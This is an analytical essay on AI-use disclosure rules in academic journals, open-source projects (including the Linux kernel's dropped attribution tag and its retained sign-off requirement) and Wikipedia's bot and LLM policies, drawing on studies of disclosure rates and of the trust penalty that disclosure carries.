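Growth in AI use is an odd test of a disclosure rule, because authors who use AI comply with the rule if they disclose it. He and Bu's second analysis is more relevant. They searched the full texts of 75,172 papers published since 2023 for statements that the authors had used AI to help with the writing, and found them in 76, or about 0.1%. But disclosure was becoming more common, rising from 0.01% of papers at the start of 2023 to 0.43% in early 2025. They estimated that by then about 40 papers showed statistical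 signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it.

Two-thirds of the papers that disclosed AI use appeared in journals with a policy. About 70% of journals had one, so we would expect roughly that share even if the policies had no effect on disclosure. The comparison is crude, because some journals publish far more papers than others.

The sample contains only 4,513 papers from 2025, so the 0.43% disclosure figure represents at most 19 papers. The search also covered only published text, so it would have missed disclosures that some journals collect through a cover letter or the submission system.

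### Where disclosure is more common

Other researchers have found higher rates. Cokyasar (2026), in *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants*, searched the full texts of a random sample of engineering articles, including paywalled ones. Four in five of the disclosures came from one publisher, so the publisher's procedures may matter a great deal.

Medical journals have counted how often authors disclose AI use when they submit manuscripts. *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, 2026) covers 25,114 manuscripts sent to 49 journals that require disclosure. *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI* (Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues) covers 82,829 manuscripts sent to the JAMA Network, a group of American medical journals. *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools by Authors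 and Reviewers* (Sarachaga and Steffens) reports a smaller count for the journal *Eurosurveillance*.

The highest rates come from computer science. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) collected the disclosure statements from two large AI conferences, EMNLP 2025 and ICLR 2026.

| Source | What the researchers counted | Share disclosing AI use |
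| --- | --- | --- |
| He and Bu | Published papers in many fields, 2023 to early 2025 | 0.1% |
| Cokyasar | Published engineering articles, 2025 | 3.7% |
| Perlis and colleagues | Submissions to 13 JAMA Network journals, 2023–2025 | 2.7% |
| AlFayyad and colleagues | Submissions to 49 BMJ Group journals, 2024 | 5.7% |
| Sarachaga and Steffens | Authors submitting to *Eurosurveillance*, 2023–2024 | 7% |
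| Mohapatra and Pruthi | Papers accepted at EMNLP 2025 | 40% |
| Mohapatra and Pruthi | Papers submitted to ICLR 2026 | 64% |

Low disclosure is therefore not inevitable. The conference papers are more recent than most of the others, and their authors work on this technology, so those authors probably use it more and have less to fear from admitting it.

### Why a disclosure rate is not a compliance rate

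In October 2026, Li, Chase and colleagues (2026), in *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software*, published similar measurements for scientific software. They searched the records of 11 quantum computing projects and eight other scientific projects written in the programming language Python. In the median quantum project, 0.43% of pull requests from January to September 2026 carried an AI disclosure, compared with 4.56% in the median comparison project. (It is a coincidence that He and Bu also arrived at 0.43%.)

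All eight comparison projects ask about AI in the template that contributors fill in when they open a pull request, while only three of the 11 quantum projects do. The template may explain some of the gap in disclosure rates. But rates varied more within each group than between the two, and the comparison projects are also much larger and more widely used.

One person can also produce most of a project's disclosures. In one project, half of the commits (saved code changes) from 2026 included a disclosure, but a single maintainer had made 1,107 of the project's 1,145 commits with disclosures, so readers can learn almost nothing about the other contributors from that rate.

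Li and colleagues treat recorded disclosure as a lower bound on AI use. Calculating a compliance rate would also require knowing how many contributions used AI in a way that the rule covers, which the public record doesn't show. Suppose 46 of a project's 1,000 pull requests disclose AI use. If 50 should have disclosed it, the compliance rate would be 92%, but if 500 should have, it would be only about 9%.

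Surveys suggest that the true number is high, but they don't establish what it is. Among 917 people in the quantum software community who answered a question about AI, 715 said they used it for quantum tasks, but they might not have used it for any particular pull request. The same problem affects the medical journals. AlFayyad and colleagues compare their 5.7% with surveys in which 28% to 76% of researchers reported using AI, but those surveys asked about research in general rather than about one manuscript.

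### Fear of being judged

He and Bu suggest that authors don't disclose AI use partly because they worry about what editors and reviewers will think. Schilke and Reimann (2025) ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people in total, and their results indicate that the worry is reasonable. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Trust still fell when the person explained that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had reviewed it.

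The same researchers, Schilke and Reimann, later replicated the effect in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* In the main experiment, 94 people imagined working in a warehouse and read a letter from the managing director dismissing a colleague. Some learned that he had drafted it with ChatGPT, while the rest saw only a loading icon. Average trust in him was 2.38 with the disclosure and 2.81 without, a difference of just under half a standard deviation (d = 0.46). With so few participants, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.87, but a further experiment with the same design showed the same pattern.

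Independent teams have also found a penalty. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* covers 16 preregistered experiments in which 27,491 people rated creative writing lower when they believed AI had written it or helped write it. In *The disclosure dilemma* (2025), an experiment with 1,500 people, disclosing AI use in public health messages made the messages less credible. Disclosure didn't hurt the credibility of the institution behind them, but the institution did lose credibility when the AI use came out later.

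Other results are more favourable to disclosure. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a study of news articles, detailed disclosures lowered readers' trust but one-line disclosures did not. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) cites an advertising study in which disclosure had both positive and negative effects. Mohapatra and Pruthi describe an experiment by Akpinar and colleagues (2026) in which people read research abstracts. Without disclosure, readers speculated about where the text had come from. Disclosure removed those suspicions and increased trust. Readers rated abstracts clearest when they were labelled as written by a human and edited by AI.

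That last setting is the closest to a journal. A dismissal letter is close to a worst case, because the reader especially wants to know that a person took care over it. Schilke and Reimann think disclosure lowers trust by making the work seem unusual, which makes its author seem less committed and sincere. If so, the loss of trust should fade as AI use becomes normal. This fits the experiment at Microsoft, where a label disclosing AI use had no detectable effect.

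These experiments all measure how an audience reacts. They don't show how many authors stay silent because they expect that reaction, though the 64% at ICLR suggests that in some fields fear of it doesn't stop most people from disclosing.

### Unclear thresholds

Many authors may believe that the rule doesn't cover what they did. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox, 2026) reviewed the policies of 11 major publishers. Most of the policies exempt minor help with grammar and style but require disclosure of more substantive uses, such as generating text, code or figures.

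The line between minor help and substantial use is hard to draw. In sessions with 11 academics, a professor said that she only asked AI to improve her language, and "it would never cross my mind to declare that". She then remembered that she had also used it to come up with titles. Another participant would disclose AI use only if it was "substantial", and wanted the rules to set a clear threshold.

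Researchers also disagree about which uses of AI should be disclosed. Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer scientists to rate the need to disclose AI use in 21 research tasks, from 1 (no need to disclose) to 5 (always disclose). The average was 2.95, and opinions varied widely. Respondents thought disclosure was most necessary for generating synthetic data, developing theories and proposing hypotheses, and much less necessary for improving readability. But the most common disclosures in the conference papers were about using AI to polish text and edit code.

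Similarly, 87% of authors who disclosed AI use in the BMJ Group's manuscripts said it had improved their writing. This may be what most authors use AI for, but it is also the safest use to admit. Some of Ahmetoglu and colleagues' participants worried that a phrase like "used to improve grammar" could hide much more extensive use.

Unclear thresholds for disclosure could explain much of He and Bu's ratio of 40 to one. An author who used AI to polish their English might have read the policy and correctly concluded that it didn't apply.

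### Not knowing the rule

Many academics don't know the disclosure rules. Eight of the 11 in those sessions had never written a disclosure statement, and even some experienced reviewers and editors knew little about the requirements. Others know only some of the rules. *Eurosurveillance* requires authors to give the version of the AI tool they used, but only 13 of the 70 who disclosed AI use did so.

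JAMA Network journals, though, require authors to answer questions about AI use when they submit, and only 2.7% of manuscripts declared any. The submitting author may not know what every co-author did, but authors can't easily overlook a question they have to answer, so ignorance of the rule can't explain much of the nondisclosure at these journals.

Asking directly probably helps. At *JAMA Network Open*, one of these journals, authors declared AI use in 4.1% of submissions. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) ran a detector on the same journal's published articles and classified 11.2% as containing AI-generated text as of March 2025. This gap is about three to one rather than 40 to one, although submitted and published papers aren't the same population and the two methods differ from He and Bu's.

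### No way to check

Participants in the DAISY study described disclosure as an honour system. One asked how anyone would catch an author who used AI without saying so, and whether journals even wanted to. One journal, the *Journal of Educational Evaluation for Health Professions*, doesn't ask for disclosure because its office can't screen for AI consistently (He and Bu).

Detectors can be accurate about some kinds of text. Evanko and Di Natale, in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, applied one to manuscripts submitted to AACR's journals. The detector flagged only 40 of 18,467 abstracts (0.22%) from before ChatGPT's release, but 23% of those from 2024. At that error rate, about 1% of the 2024 flags would be false alarms. AACR requires authors to disclose AI use, yet Price (2025), in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer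 Reviews*, quotes a report in *Nature* that fewer than 25% of authors disclosed using AI.

However, a detector can't show whether an author broke the rule. AACR's detector couldn't distinguish text that AI wrote from text that it translated or edited. The one used on *JAMA Network Open* flagged only 40% of the papers whose authors had disclosed using a language model. *AI and the research assistant* (2026), a study of economics working papers, found that only about one in seven of the papers that disclosed AI use were flagged, and about one in eight of the flagged papers disclosed it. Most economists who disclosed AI use had used it on their data or code, which a prose detector can't detect.

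In the earlier inequality, the chance of detection, p, is close to zero for many uses, so the prospect of even slight harm to an author's reputation is enough to deter disclosure. Fear of that harm and the low chance of detection both discourage disclosure, and existing studies can't separate their effects. A journal could do so by telling a random half of its authors that it screens for AI text and comparing their disclosure rate with the other half's. Schilke and Reimann argue that a mandatory rule needs robust enforcement, because otherwise authors who comply suffer the reputational harm while those who conceal their AI use avoid it.

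### The case for disclosure rules

He and Bu still see value in these policies. Most make clear that human authors are fully responsible for AI-generated content. By asking for disclosure, a journal also signals that authors may use AI if they are open about it, which could gradually reduce the stigma.

The rules may also need more time to work, since a paper can take many months to reach publication. Declarations of AI use at the JAMA Network rose from 1.6% of manuscripts in September 2023 to 4.2% in May 2025, although part of that increase must reflect growing use. A rule's effect can also wear off. After AACR banned its peer reviewers from using AI in late 2023, detected AI text in reviews fell for one quarter and then started rising again.

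The most practical argument for disclosure is that it helps reviewers. Maintainers in Li and colleagues' survey described spending time working out how contributors had used AI, even when the contribution was otherwise acceptable. An honest statement would save them that work. Disclosure can also make people more careful. In the news study, readers checked sources more often after either kind of disclosure.

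A disclosure statement has to be specific to be useful in this way, and many aren't. Disclosure also does little by itself to make anyone responsible. Respondents to Mohapatra and Pruthi's survey consistently expected authors to accept responsibility for AI-assisted work, but 98% of the statements at EMNLP and 77% at ICLR didn't mention responsibility. This omission matters less in journals, because the named authors are responsible anyway. One economics journal in He and Bu's study makes disclosure optional but still holds authors solely responsible for any errors that AI introduces. An open-source project may know a contributor only by a username, which is one reason some projects also require a sign-off.

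### Making disclosure easier

Ahmetoglu and colleagues built an online form, DAISY, to help authors write better disclosure statements. It lists six activities, including brainstorming, coding, drafting and language editing, and the author rates AI's role in each as none, low, medium or high. The form also asks which tools were used, what data was shared with them and how people reviewed the output. It then generates a statement that the author can edit. The researchers estimate that the process takes five to ten minutes.

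The researchers tested DAISY with 31 academics, who each chose a paper they had co-written. Participants wrote a disclosure statement first unaided and then with DAISY. The researchers scored each statement for six elements that publishers ask for: the tool, its version, where in the paper the authors used it, for what purpose, how much, and an acceptance of responsibility.

| | Unaided | DAISY, automatic | DAISY, edited |
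| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elements included (of 6) | 1.90 | 4.42 | 4.19 |
| Length in characters | 260 | 388 | 388 |
| Comfort using the statement (0–10) | 6.68 | 7.16 | 8.00 |
| Participants who preferred it | 9 | 7 | 15 |

The gain in completeness is large and statistically significant, but some of it is expected because the form prompts for the elements the researchers counted. The share of statements that accepted responsibility, for example, rose from 16% to 81%. The differences in comfort could be due to chance (p = 0.137). Everyone wrote the unaided statement first, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or more time to think about the question.

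One participant's statements suggest that the form can make disclosures more complete as well as tidier. The participant disclosed using ChatGPT for grammar when unaided, and with DAISY added that they had used AI to draft or rewrite some text and to produce or revise several figures. Another realised while filling in the form that their translation tools might count as AI assistance. A list of activities can therefore help people who are unsure what counts as AI use or have forgotten how they used it. In an experiment that Ahmetoglu and colleagues cite, people who had written with AI often couldn't correctly recall a week later which ideas and sentences were their own.

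The study didn't test whether DAISY would lead more people to disclose, because every participant had agreed to write a statement. It also didn't check the statements against what participants had actually done, or show them to reviewers. Reviewers' reactions could matter, because DAISY produces longer and more specific statements, and in the news study the detailed disclosures were the ones that reduced trust in the writers.

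## Human sign-off and attribution tags in open-source projects

Many open-source projects ask a named person to sign off on each contribution. Some also ask for an attribution tag, a short standard line attached to a code change to record the use of AI. In 2026 the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, introduced rules on both in a single document. By November they had dropped the tag and kept the sign-off rule.

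### What 281 projects chose

In *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026) searched 2,000 of the most popular active projects on GitHub for rules about AI contributions. They looked for dedicated policy files, for AI-related words in contributor guides, and for the word "policy" in the instruction files that coding agents read. After removing false matches by hand, they had 245 projects and added 36 well-known projects and organisations, including the Linux kernel and the Apache Software Foundation. Each of the three researchers classified a third of the 281 policies. As a check, two of them independently classified 30 policies on six dimensions and agreed on 162 of 180 judgements.

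This search found a policy in only about one in eight of the 2,000 projects, so the results describe projects that chose to write rules.

| Use of AI for | Permitted or encouraged | Forbidden | No guidance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code contributions | 83.3% | 14.9% | 1.8% |
| Communication, such as comments and code reviews | 14.6% | 27.8% | 57.7% |
| Issues, bug reports and security reports | 16.7% | 14.6% | 68.7% |

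Permission usually comes with conditions. Two-thirds of the policies (67.3%) require close human involvement, meaning contributors must review, test or understand what they submit. Nearly half (48.8%) require disclosure, and 43.4% make the human contributor accountable.

Accountability therefore appears in fewer policies than disclosure does, but projects disagree about it less. No policy releases contributors from responsibility for their code, while 13 exempt them from disclosing AI use. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026), an earlier study of 118 policies, quotes some of these waivers. The database project ClickHouse calls AI "a normal developer's tool", like a keyboard. The Goose project, which develops an AI agent, tells contributors that it would be odd if they hadn't used AI.

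Projects that require disclosure differ in what they require. Most of those that specify a location choose the pull request description, and commit messages make up about a quarter of the locations named. Some projects require the name of the tool, and others require a description of how the contributor used it. Many require disclosure only when AI use was "significant" or "substantial", the same vague threshold that troubled academics. The game engine Godot is unusual in giving a number. It presumes that a change of under 15 lines is trivial.

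These rules are still changing. Hora and colleagues also traced every edit to 92 files devoted to AI policy. Projects had created 84 of these files in 2026 and had already revised about half of the 92. Only 31 of the 196 commit messages clearly explained a change, and most of those described stricter or clearer rules. One project required proof that AI-assisted pull requests work, another made human communication mandatory, and a third added a policy for sign-offs. Five edits only made a policy easier to find, which suggests that contributors had been missing it. At least one project, NetBox, loosened its rules by replacing its ban on AI-generated pull requests with guidance for agents.

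The earlier study found that 78% of policies allowed AI-assisted contributions. Hora and colleagues take the rise to 83.3% as a sign that projects aren't becoming more restrictive. The rise is weak evidence of a trend because the new sample covers less popular projects and 36 chosen by hand. The studies also used different categories, since the earlier one counted policies that discourage AI and the later one counted policies that forbid it.

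### Rules against crediting the agent

Projects also write rules for the agents themselves, in instruction files usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) reports that 26.3% of 22,854 popular, active GitHub projects had at least one such file in October 2026. Zarzycki used language models to split the files into 341,852 statements and classify them.

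Among projects with rules on commit messages, 7.5% forbid the agent from crediting AI in them, while about 3.5% (59 projects) require it. Rules on pull request descriptions more often require disclosure (5.8%) than forbid it (1.9%). Most projects with such rules don't mention AI attribution.

The instruction files give no reason for 74% of their directives. Some of the policies that Hora and colleagues collected are more informative. Requests, a widely used Python library, accepts code written with a language model, but contributors must remove any tag naming the model as co-author and "take full ownership of every line". RustPython forbids the tag "Co-authored-by" for agents and requires "Assisted-by" instead. Its maintainers clearly want to know that AI took part, so they are probably objecting to the suggestion that the agent is an author. A pull request description is also mainly for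 the reviewer, who can act on it immediately, while a commit message stays in the project's history and gives people credit for their work.

Default settings probably explain some of the imbalance too. Claude Code adds attribution lines by default, so only projects that don't want them need a rule, and the two-to-one ratio may exaggerate how many projects object. Defaults can't be the whole explanation, though, because Claude Code also adds attribution to pull requests, where more projects require disclosure than forbid it.

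The percentages are also rough. When Zarzycki classified 60 statements by hand, the models' subject areas matched his for only 43% to 50% of them. He didn't separately check whether the models had correctly classified rules as requirements or prohibitions.

### The Developer Certificate of Origin

Kernel developers submit changes, called patches, by email. When a maintainer accepts a patch, its description becomes part of the kernel's permanent history. The description ends with standard lines, called tags, that record who wrote, reviewed or tested the patch.

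One of these tags, "Signed-off-by", was compulsory long before AI coding tools existed. Contributors add it with their name to certify the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), which states that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. They may have written all or part of it themselves, adapted earlier work under a suitable licence, or received it from someone who made the same certification. They also agree that the project will keep a public record of the contribution and the sign-off. A maintainer who passes the patch on adds another sign-off, so anyone can trace the code back through the named people who submitted it or passed it on.

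The certificate covers where code came from and whether the project may legally use it, but not whether the code works or whether the signer has read it closely.

### How Linux got an attribution tag

In June 2025 the kernel developer Sasha Levin gave a conference talk about using a large language model (LLM) to write a kernel patch. LWN, a news site that covers Linux development, reported that the use of an LLM surprised some developers, including the maintainer who had accepted the patch. The maintainer had known that Levin was responsible for the patch, but not that an LLM had been used to write it.

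Developers then proposed competing rules. Gilbert (2025) proposed in *[RFC PATCH] docs* that contributors disclose automatically generated code with a new tag, "Generated-by". Konstantin Ryabitsev replied that the kernel had always included plenty of generated material, such as auto-formatted code and unit tests, that nobody had to declare. Levin proposed instructions for AI assistants, including that they use "Co-developed-by", an existing tag for people who write a patch together.

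According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the kernel's leading developers agreed at their Maintainers Summit in late 2025 that a human must be accountable for every patch, that purely machine-generated submissions are unwelcome, and that developers should disclose their tools. Levin promised to put this in writing but didn't commit to enforcing it.

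Levin's *[PATCH] README* first added the rules to the kernel's main introductory file. Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the documentation, worried that material for AI tools would take over a file meant for humans, and suggested a separate document. In the second version, which shipped with Linux 7.0, the introductory file only requires AI assistants to read that document before contributing.

The kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* document forbids agents from adding a "Signed-off-by" tag, because only humans can legally certify the DCO. The person submitting the patch must review all the AI-generated code, check its licensing, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility. The sign-off therefore covers review as well as origin, which goes well beyond the DCO's wording.

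The document also asked for an attribution tag. Its wording was weaker here, because agents "MUST NOT" sign off while contributions "should" include the tag. Developers revised the tag once and then removed it:

| Version | What a contributor using Claude would write |
| --- | --- |
| Linux 7.0 | Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus |
| After the July 2026 proposal | Assisted-by: LLM |
| By November 2026 | No tag |

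A separate set of guidelines covers all tool-generated content. Hansen wrote in the January 2026 commit introducing them that they set out expectations kernel developers had held for years and contained no fundamentally new rules. The guidelines ask contributors to understand their whole submission, be ready to answer reviewers, and disclose where the content came from. They suggest putting this disclosure in the patch description or in the cover letter, an email that introduces a set of patches. The guidelines apply even to a description that the contributor translated from another language.

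### How developers came to abandon the tag

The tag had practical problems from the start. In March 2026 Van Assche pointed out that checkpatch, the kernel's tool for finding mistakes in patches, issued a warning when contributors followed the new rule and included the tag. The same month, Corbet noticed that the main guide to submitting patches didn't mention the requirement, and added a short note "in the hope that a few more contributors will see it."

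In July, the kernel maintainer Christian Brauner questioned why attribution tags needed to name the model. Brauner complained in *[PATCH RFC] coding-assistants* that the kernel's history was starting to work like free advertising for AI companies and their proprietary models, and argued that a plain "Assisted-by: LLM" would still warn reviewers to look carefully. Kicinski agreed, and had already set up his version-control software to remove model names automatically.

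In a reply to Brauner, one developer suggested that model names could help identify suspect commits if a court ruled against a particular model on copyright, or if a model turned out to tend to introduce certain security flaws, but couldn't say whether either use would ever arise. Theodore Ts'o, quoted in an email from Carvalho Chehab, said that some developers might be using unreleased models whose names weren't public.

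Others wanted to abolish the tag. Jeff Layton proposed this in a patch archived by syzbot, arguing that people didn't follow the rule consistently, that the tag gave companies free advertising and that it had no clear purpose. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, disagreed because he used it. He replied that he needed a sign that he should evaluate a patch differently, and didn't care about statistics or the exact wording. Laurent Pinchart needed the same information when a patch arrived, but not necessarily as a tag.

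Developers also couldn't agree on how much AI help should require the tag. One listed several levels, from having a model write a patch in one go to using one and then reviewing its work carefully, and asked which ones did. Hildenbrand thought reviewers needed to know the extent of AI use, and gave made-up tags as examples, one for using an LLM to translate the commit message and another for using it for "everything and I have no clue what any in here does". Ryabitsev showed that an agent could easily add such notes itself, for example "LLM [design, codegen, tests]".

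On 22 July Corbet posted a version of Brauner's patch that cut the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM". He wrote in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* that he was nervous about applying it because he didn't think it was his role to set policy and wanted to be sure of a consensus. He added that at least one maintainer removed the tags before applying patches, which "would seem to undermine the whole policy", and asked whether the shorter version would end that practice. By early September the shorter version was in *AI Coding Assistants*, part of the Linux kernel documentation.

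The shorter tag addressed the complaint about advertising, but it didn't solve the problem of contributors who didn't know the rule or didn't want to declare AI use. In October Levin, who had written the original document, proposed removing the requirement. According to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), he pointed out that about 10% of the 18,533 commits in the nearly finished Linux 7.3 carried the tag, while developers believed AI use was much more widespread. Many contributors were unaware of the tag, and others left it out deliberately. Kroah-Hartman now supported Levin's proposal.

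Ten percent of those commits is about 1,850. In *AI in Linux*, DeVault (2026) counted just over 1,200 tagged commits in the whole period from September 2025 to late July 2026. The two counts may not be strictly comparable, but developers were probably using the tag more than ever when they gave it up. More AI use, a simpler tag and better publicity could all have contributed to the rise, but none of them helped maintainers interpret the other 90% of commits.

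Pinchart argued that clear expectations about AI were necessary even if some contributors ignored them. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and has the final say on the kernel, responded by attacking "this whole idiotic concept of 'don't use AI for X'". In his view, developers should understand their code, and their use of AI doesn't show whether they do. He suggested sarcastically that the project might as well ban compilers. His argument is stronger against a ban than against a rule that only requires disclosure.

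On 15 October, Posch (2026) reported in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* that the change had been made. Linuxiac cautioned a day later that it had not yet been merged. The change was in place by 5 November, when the Linux kernel documentation no longer contained the section on attribution or the instruction for agents to add the tag. The documentation still banned agents from signing off and left full responsibility with the submitter.

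The January guidelines still ask for openness, so the title of Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) is overstated. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a blog post critical of the decision, quotes LWN's report that maintainers still want to know how a contributor created a patch. The maintainers agreed that this information belongs in the cover letter rather than the permanent description. Reviewers can still get it, but someone investigating a bug years later would have to search old emails.

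LPAR objects that nobody will be able to tell whether AI-written code caused a serious defect, and that Linux's licence could become unenforceable in the United States because purely AI-generated work has no copyright there. The worry about defects is reasonable, although a tag on 10% of commits would have missed much of the AI-written code. The licence argument is weaker, because the official guidance LPAR quotes lets people claim copyright in the parts they wrote themselves, and Linux contains decades of human-written code.

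### Why the sign-off rule survived

None of the proposals to change the tag altered the rule on sign-offs. Layton's patch, for example, deleted 32 lines of documentation but kept that rule.

Habit must be part of the reason. Kernel contributors already signed off every patch, so the new document added no step and only barred agents from signing off for them. The attribution tag was an extra step with its own format and an unclear threshold for when to use it.

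A missing sign-off is also easy to notice because every patch needs one, but an AI-assisted patch without an "Assisted-by" tag looks exactly like a patch written without AI. In the earlier inequality, the chance of detection, p, is close to one for a contributor who forgets to sign off and close to zero for one who leaves out the tag, so the sign-off rule depends much less on goodwill.

The same difference affects how useful the tag is to a reviewer. Suppose AI helped with 40% of patches (an invented figure) and 10% of all patches carry an honest tag. Of every 100 patches, 90 are untagged, and AI helped with 30 of those. A reviewer who took a missing tag to mean no AI help would be wrong a third of the time. This may be why Kroah-Hartman, who had valued the tag as a signal, stopped defending it.

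The sign-off also identifies someone who can answer questions and fix bugs. "Assisted-by: Claude" names a product that can't do either on its own, and Brauner thought it looked like an advertisement. Reviewers wanted to know how much contributors had relied on AI and whether they understood the result. More detailed tags could have provided some of this information, but they would have required more effort from contributors, many of whom weren't adding the simple tag.

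Developers may have accepted the sign-off rule easily because it adds little work when nobody checks most of what it now covers. A missing sign-off is obvious, but the sign-off line looks the same whether the contributor spent an hour reviewing the AI's code or never opened the file. It also doesn't show that a person added it, because Git, the version-control system kernel developers use, can insert the line automatically and an agent can run Git.

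### Signing without reading

A sign-off can therefore be as meaningless as a click on a permission prompt. If contributors add it from habit, they could all comply with a rule requiring human responsibility without affecting the quality of the code. This would be a clear case of means–ends decoupling.

Most developers keep no log of the actions they approve at a prompt, but a sign-off puts a name in a public history that people may consult for decades. When a bug appears, anyone can find out who submitted the code and who accepted it. A regular contributor like Levin has a reputation to lose, which gives him a reason to read the code before signing. That reason is much weaker for someone with a new account who wants a single patch accepted.

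Maintainers provide some protection because they sign too. Hora and Robbes quote a policy from the developers of uv, a tool for managing Python software, under which contributors remain responsible for the code they publish and the developers are responsible "for any code we merge and release". This makes it clearer who must answer for a fault, but it leaves volunteers with the careful review that a contributor may have skipped.

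Some projects try to find out whether contributors understand the code they submit. PostHog, for example, expects them to test their code and be ready to explain it. A maintainer can quickly ask why a change works, and the question is hard to answer without having read the code. But a contributor can paste the question into a chatbot, which may be one reason projects are much stricter about AI in communication than in code. According to Hora and colleagues, the database project DuckDB permits no AI-generated comments and may hide any that its maintainers believe AI wrote, though the maintainers have to guess which ones those are.

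## Bans and prior permission on Wikipedia and in open source

Asking contributors to explain their code takes maintainers' time even when the answer is good. Maintainers can save that time by deciding in advance who may contribute and with which tools. Wikipedia has done this for automated editing since 2002, when it began to allow bots provided a person approved and supervised them.

### Permission before a bot runs

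A bot on Wikipedia is a program that edits without a person deciding on each change. Some bots reverse vandalism, for example, and others deliver newsletters. Wikipedia's bot policy sets out what the operator, the person who runs the bot, has to do first:

1. The operator creates a separate account whose name shows that it is a bot and whose user page links it to the operator's own account.
2. They file a request that states precisely what the bot will do and points to any discussion showing that other editors want it done.
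3. A member of the Bot Approvals Group, a panel of technically skilled editors, usually allows a short trial. The operator reviews the trial edits and repairs any mistakes.
4. Other editors comment, and the group approves or declines the request. Approval covers only that task, and a completely new one usually needs another request.

Operators stay responsible for everything their bots do. They have to repair any damage and answer questions themselves, without using the bot's account. If a bot runs without approval, any administrator can block it immediately.

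Wikipedia's approval process for bots can be slow. The operator of CopyPatrolBot, which reports possible copyright problems, applied on 19 February 2024 and waited 23 days for permission to run a 30-day trial, according to the bot's approval request (2024). The request was still open on 30 April. But some applicants get a quick refusal. Wikipedia's page "Not ready to be a bot operator" advises them to gain more editing experience and warns them not to run the bot without approval.

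According to the policy, the standards are this high because bots can edit far faster than people, each of their edits gets less scrutiny, and a faulty bot can cause severe disruption. Volunteers would have to clean up after a faulty bot, so they have an interest in checking each bot before it runs.

The procedure probably also lasted because it suits the few people who have to follow it. Operators are supposed to be experienced editors, who already know the customs. They also benefit from approval, because an approved bot faces fewer technical limits and its edits don't clutter the default list of recent changes. The private benefit, b, in the earlier inequality is therefore above zero. The chance of detection, p, is high because other editors can easily spot an account making twenty edits a minute. The group can also approve simple, uncontroversial tasks without a trial, which lightens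 the burden where the risk is low.

### From a failed disclosure rule to a ban

Wikipedia editors found it much harder to agree on a policy for large language models. One proposal would have let people use a model's output if they checked it by hand, including its references, and disclosed which model they had used. Other editors could have removed any text that broke these rules. The proposal never reached consensus. A ban didn't attract enough support either, and in 2023 editors considered a ban too harsh because AI could save them so much work.

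Wikipedia's editors agreed on narrower measures first. In August 2025 they allowed new articles that appeared to be AI-generated to be deleted rapidly, without the usual discussion. Under a guideline that followed on 24 November, editors were not to use language models to generate new articles "from scratch" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It didn't cover additions to existing articles, and many editors regarded it as a placeholder, as Adair reported in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (2026).

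Since 20 March 2026, Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models has prohibited editors from using them to generate or rewrite article content. There are two exceptions. Editors can ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing, if they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. They can also use a model to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia, under separate rules. The current version of the guideline came from Ilyas Lebleu, an administrator who edits as Chaotic Enby and founded a volunteer group that cleans up AI-generated text.

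404 Media reported that editors accepted the guideline by 40 votes to 2. Some accounts give 44 to 2, but either way more than 95% of voters were in favour. Lebleu had doubted that such a rule could pass, because editors had been so divided. But in the run-up to the vote, "the mood was shifting, with holdouts of cautious optimism turning to genuine worry," according to an interview quoted in *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints* (Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues, 2026), an article in Wikipedia's own newspaper.

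The guideline's stated reason is that generated text often violates Wikipedia's core policies, such as the requirement that readers can verify what an article says. The failed proposal had required human editors to check and fix the text, but supporters of the ban didn't think they would. The Slop, a site that describes itself as an AI newsroom and is therefore a weak source, quotes an editor called NicheSports as saying that "almost no one reviews LLM-generated content sufficiently", although most people think they do. Programmers who click through permission prompts have much the same problem.

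Another argument was about fairness. Wikipedia's essay on large language models describes an informal social contract under which editors put significant effort into their contributions so that others don't have to clean up after them. With a chatbot, someone can produce an article much faster than a volunteer can check it.

The Slop reports a serious objection from an editor called GreenLipstickLesbian, who thought the guideline would encourage people to lie about using AI. The failed proposal would have let editors disclose AI use and keep the text. Under the ban, disclosure gives other editors a reason to remove the text, so someone who intends to use AI anyway is better off not disclosing it.

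In 2025, a programme that trains new Wikipedia editors saw more and more text with the hallmarks of AI, but its report, *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, says this use "wasn't necessarily problematic". David Lovett, who writes a newsletter about Wikipedia, told Adair that the guideline wasn't strict enough. Spanish Wikipedia bans the use of language models to create or expand articles and, unlike the guideline, has no explicit allowances for editing and translation, according to Tech Newsday's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content in articles, allows limited editing use*.

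The ban's main practical advantage is its simplicity. Hannah Clover, another experienced editor, praised its clarity and said that editors had long frowned on AI-written text. So the guideline mostly made an existing norm official, which helps explain why it passed so easily even though it was stricter than the rules that had failed.

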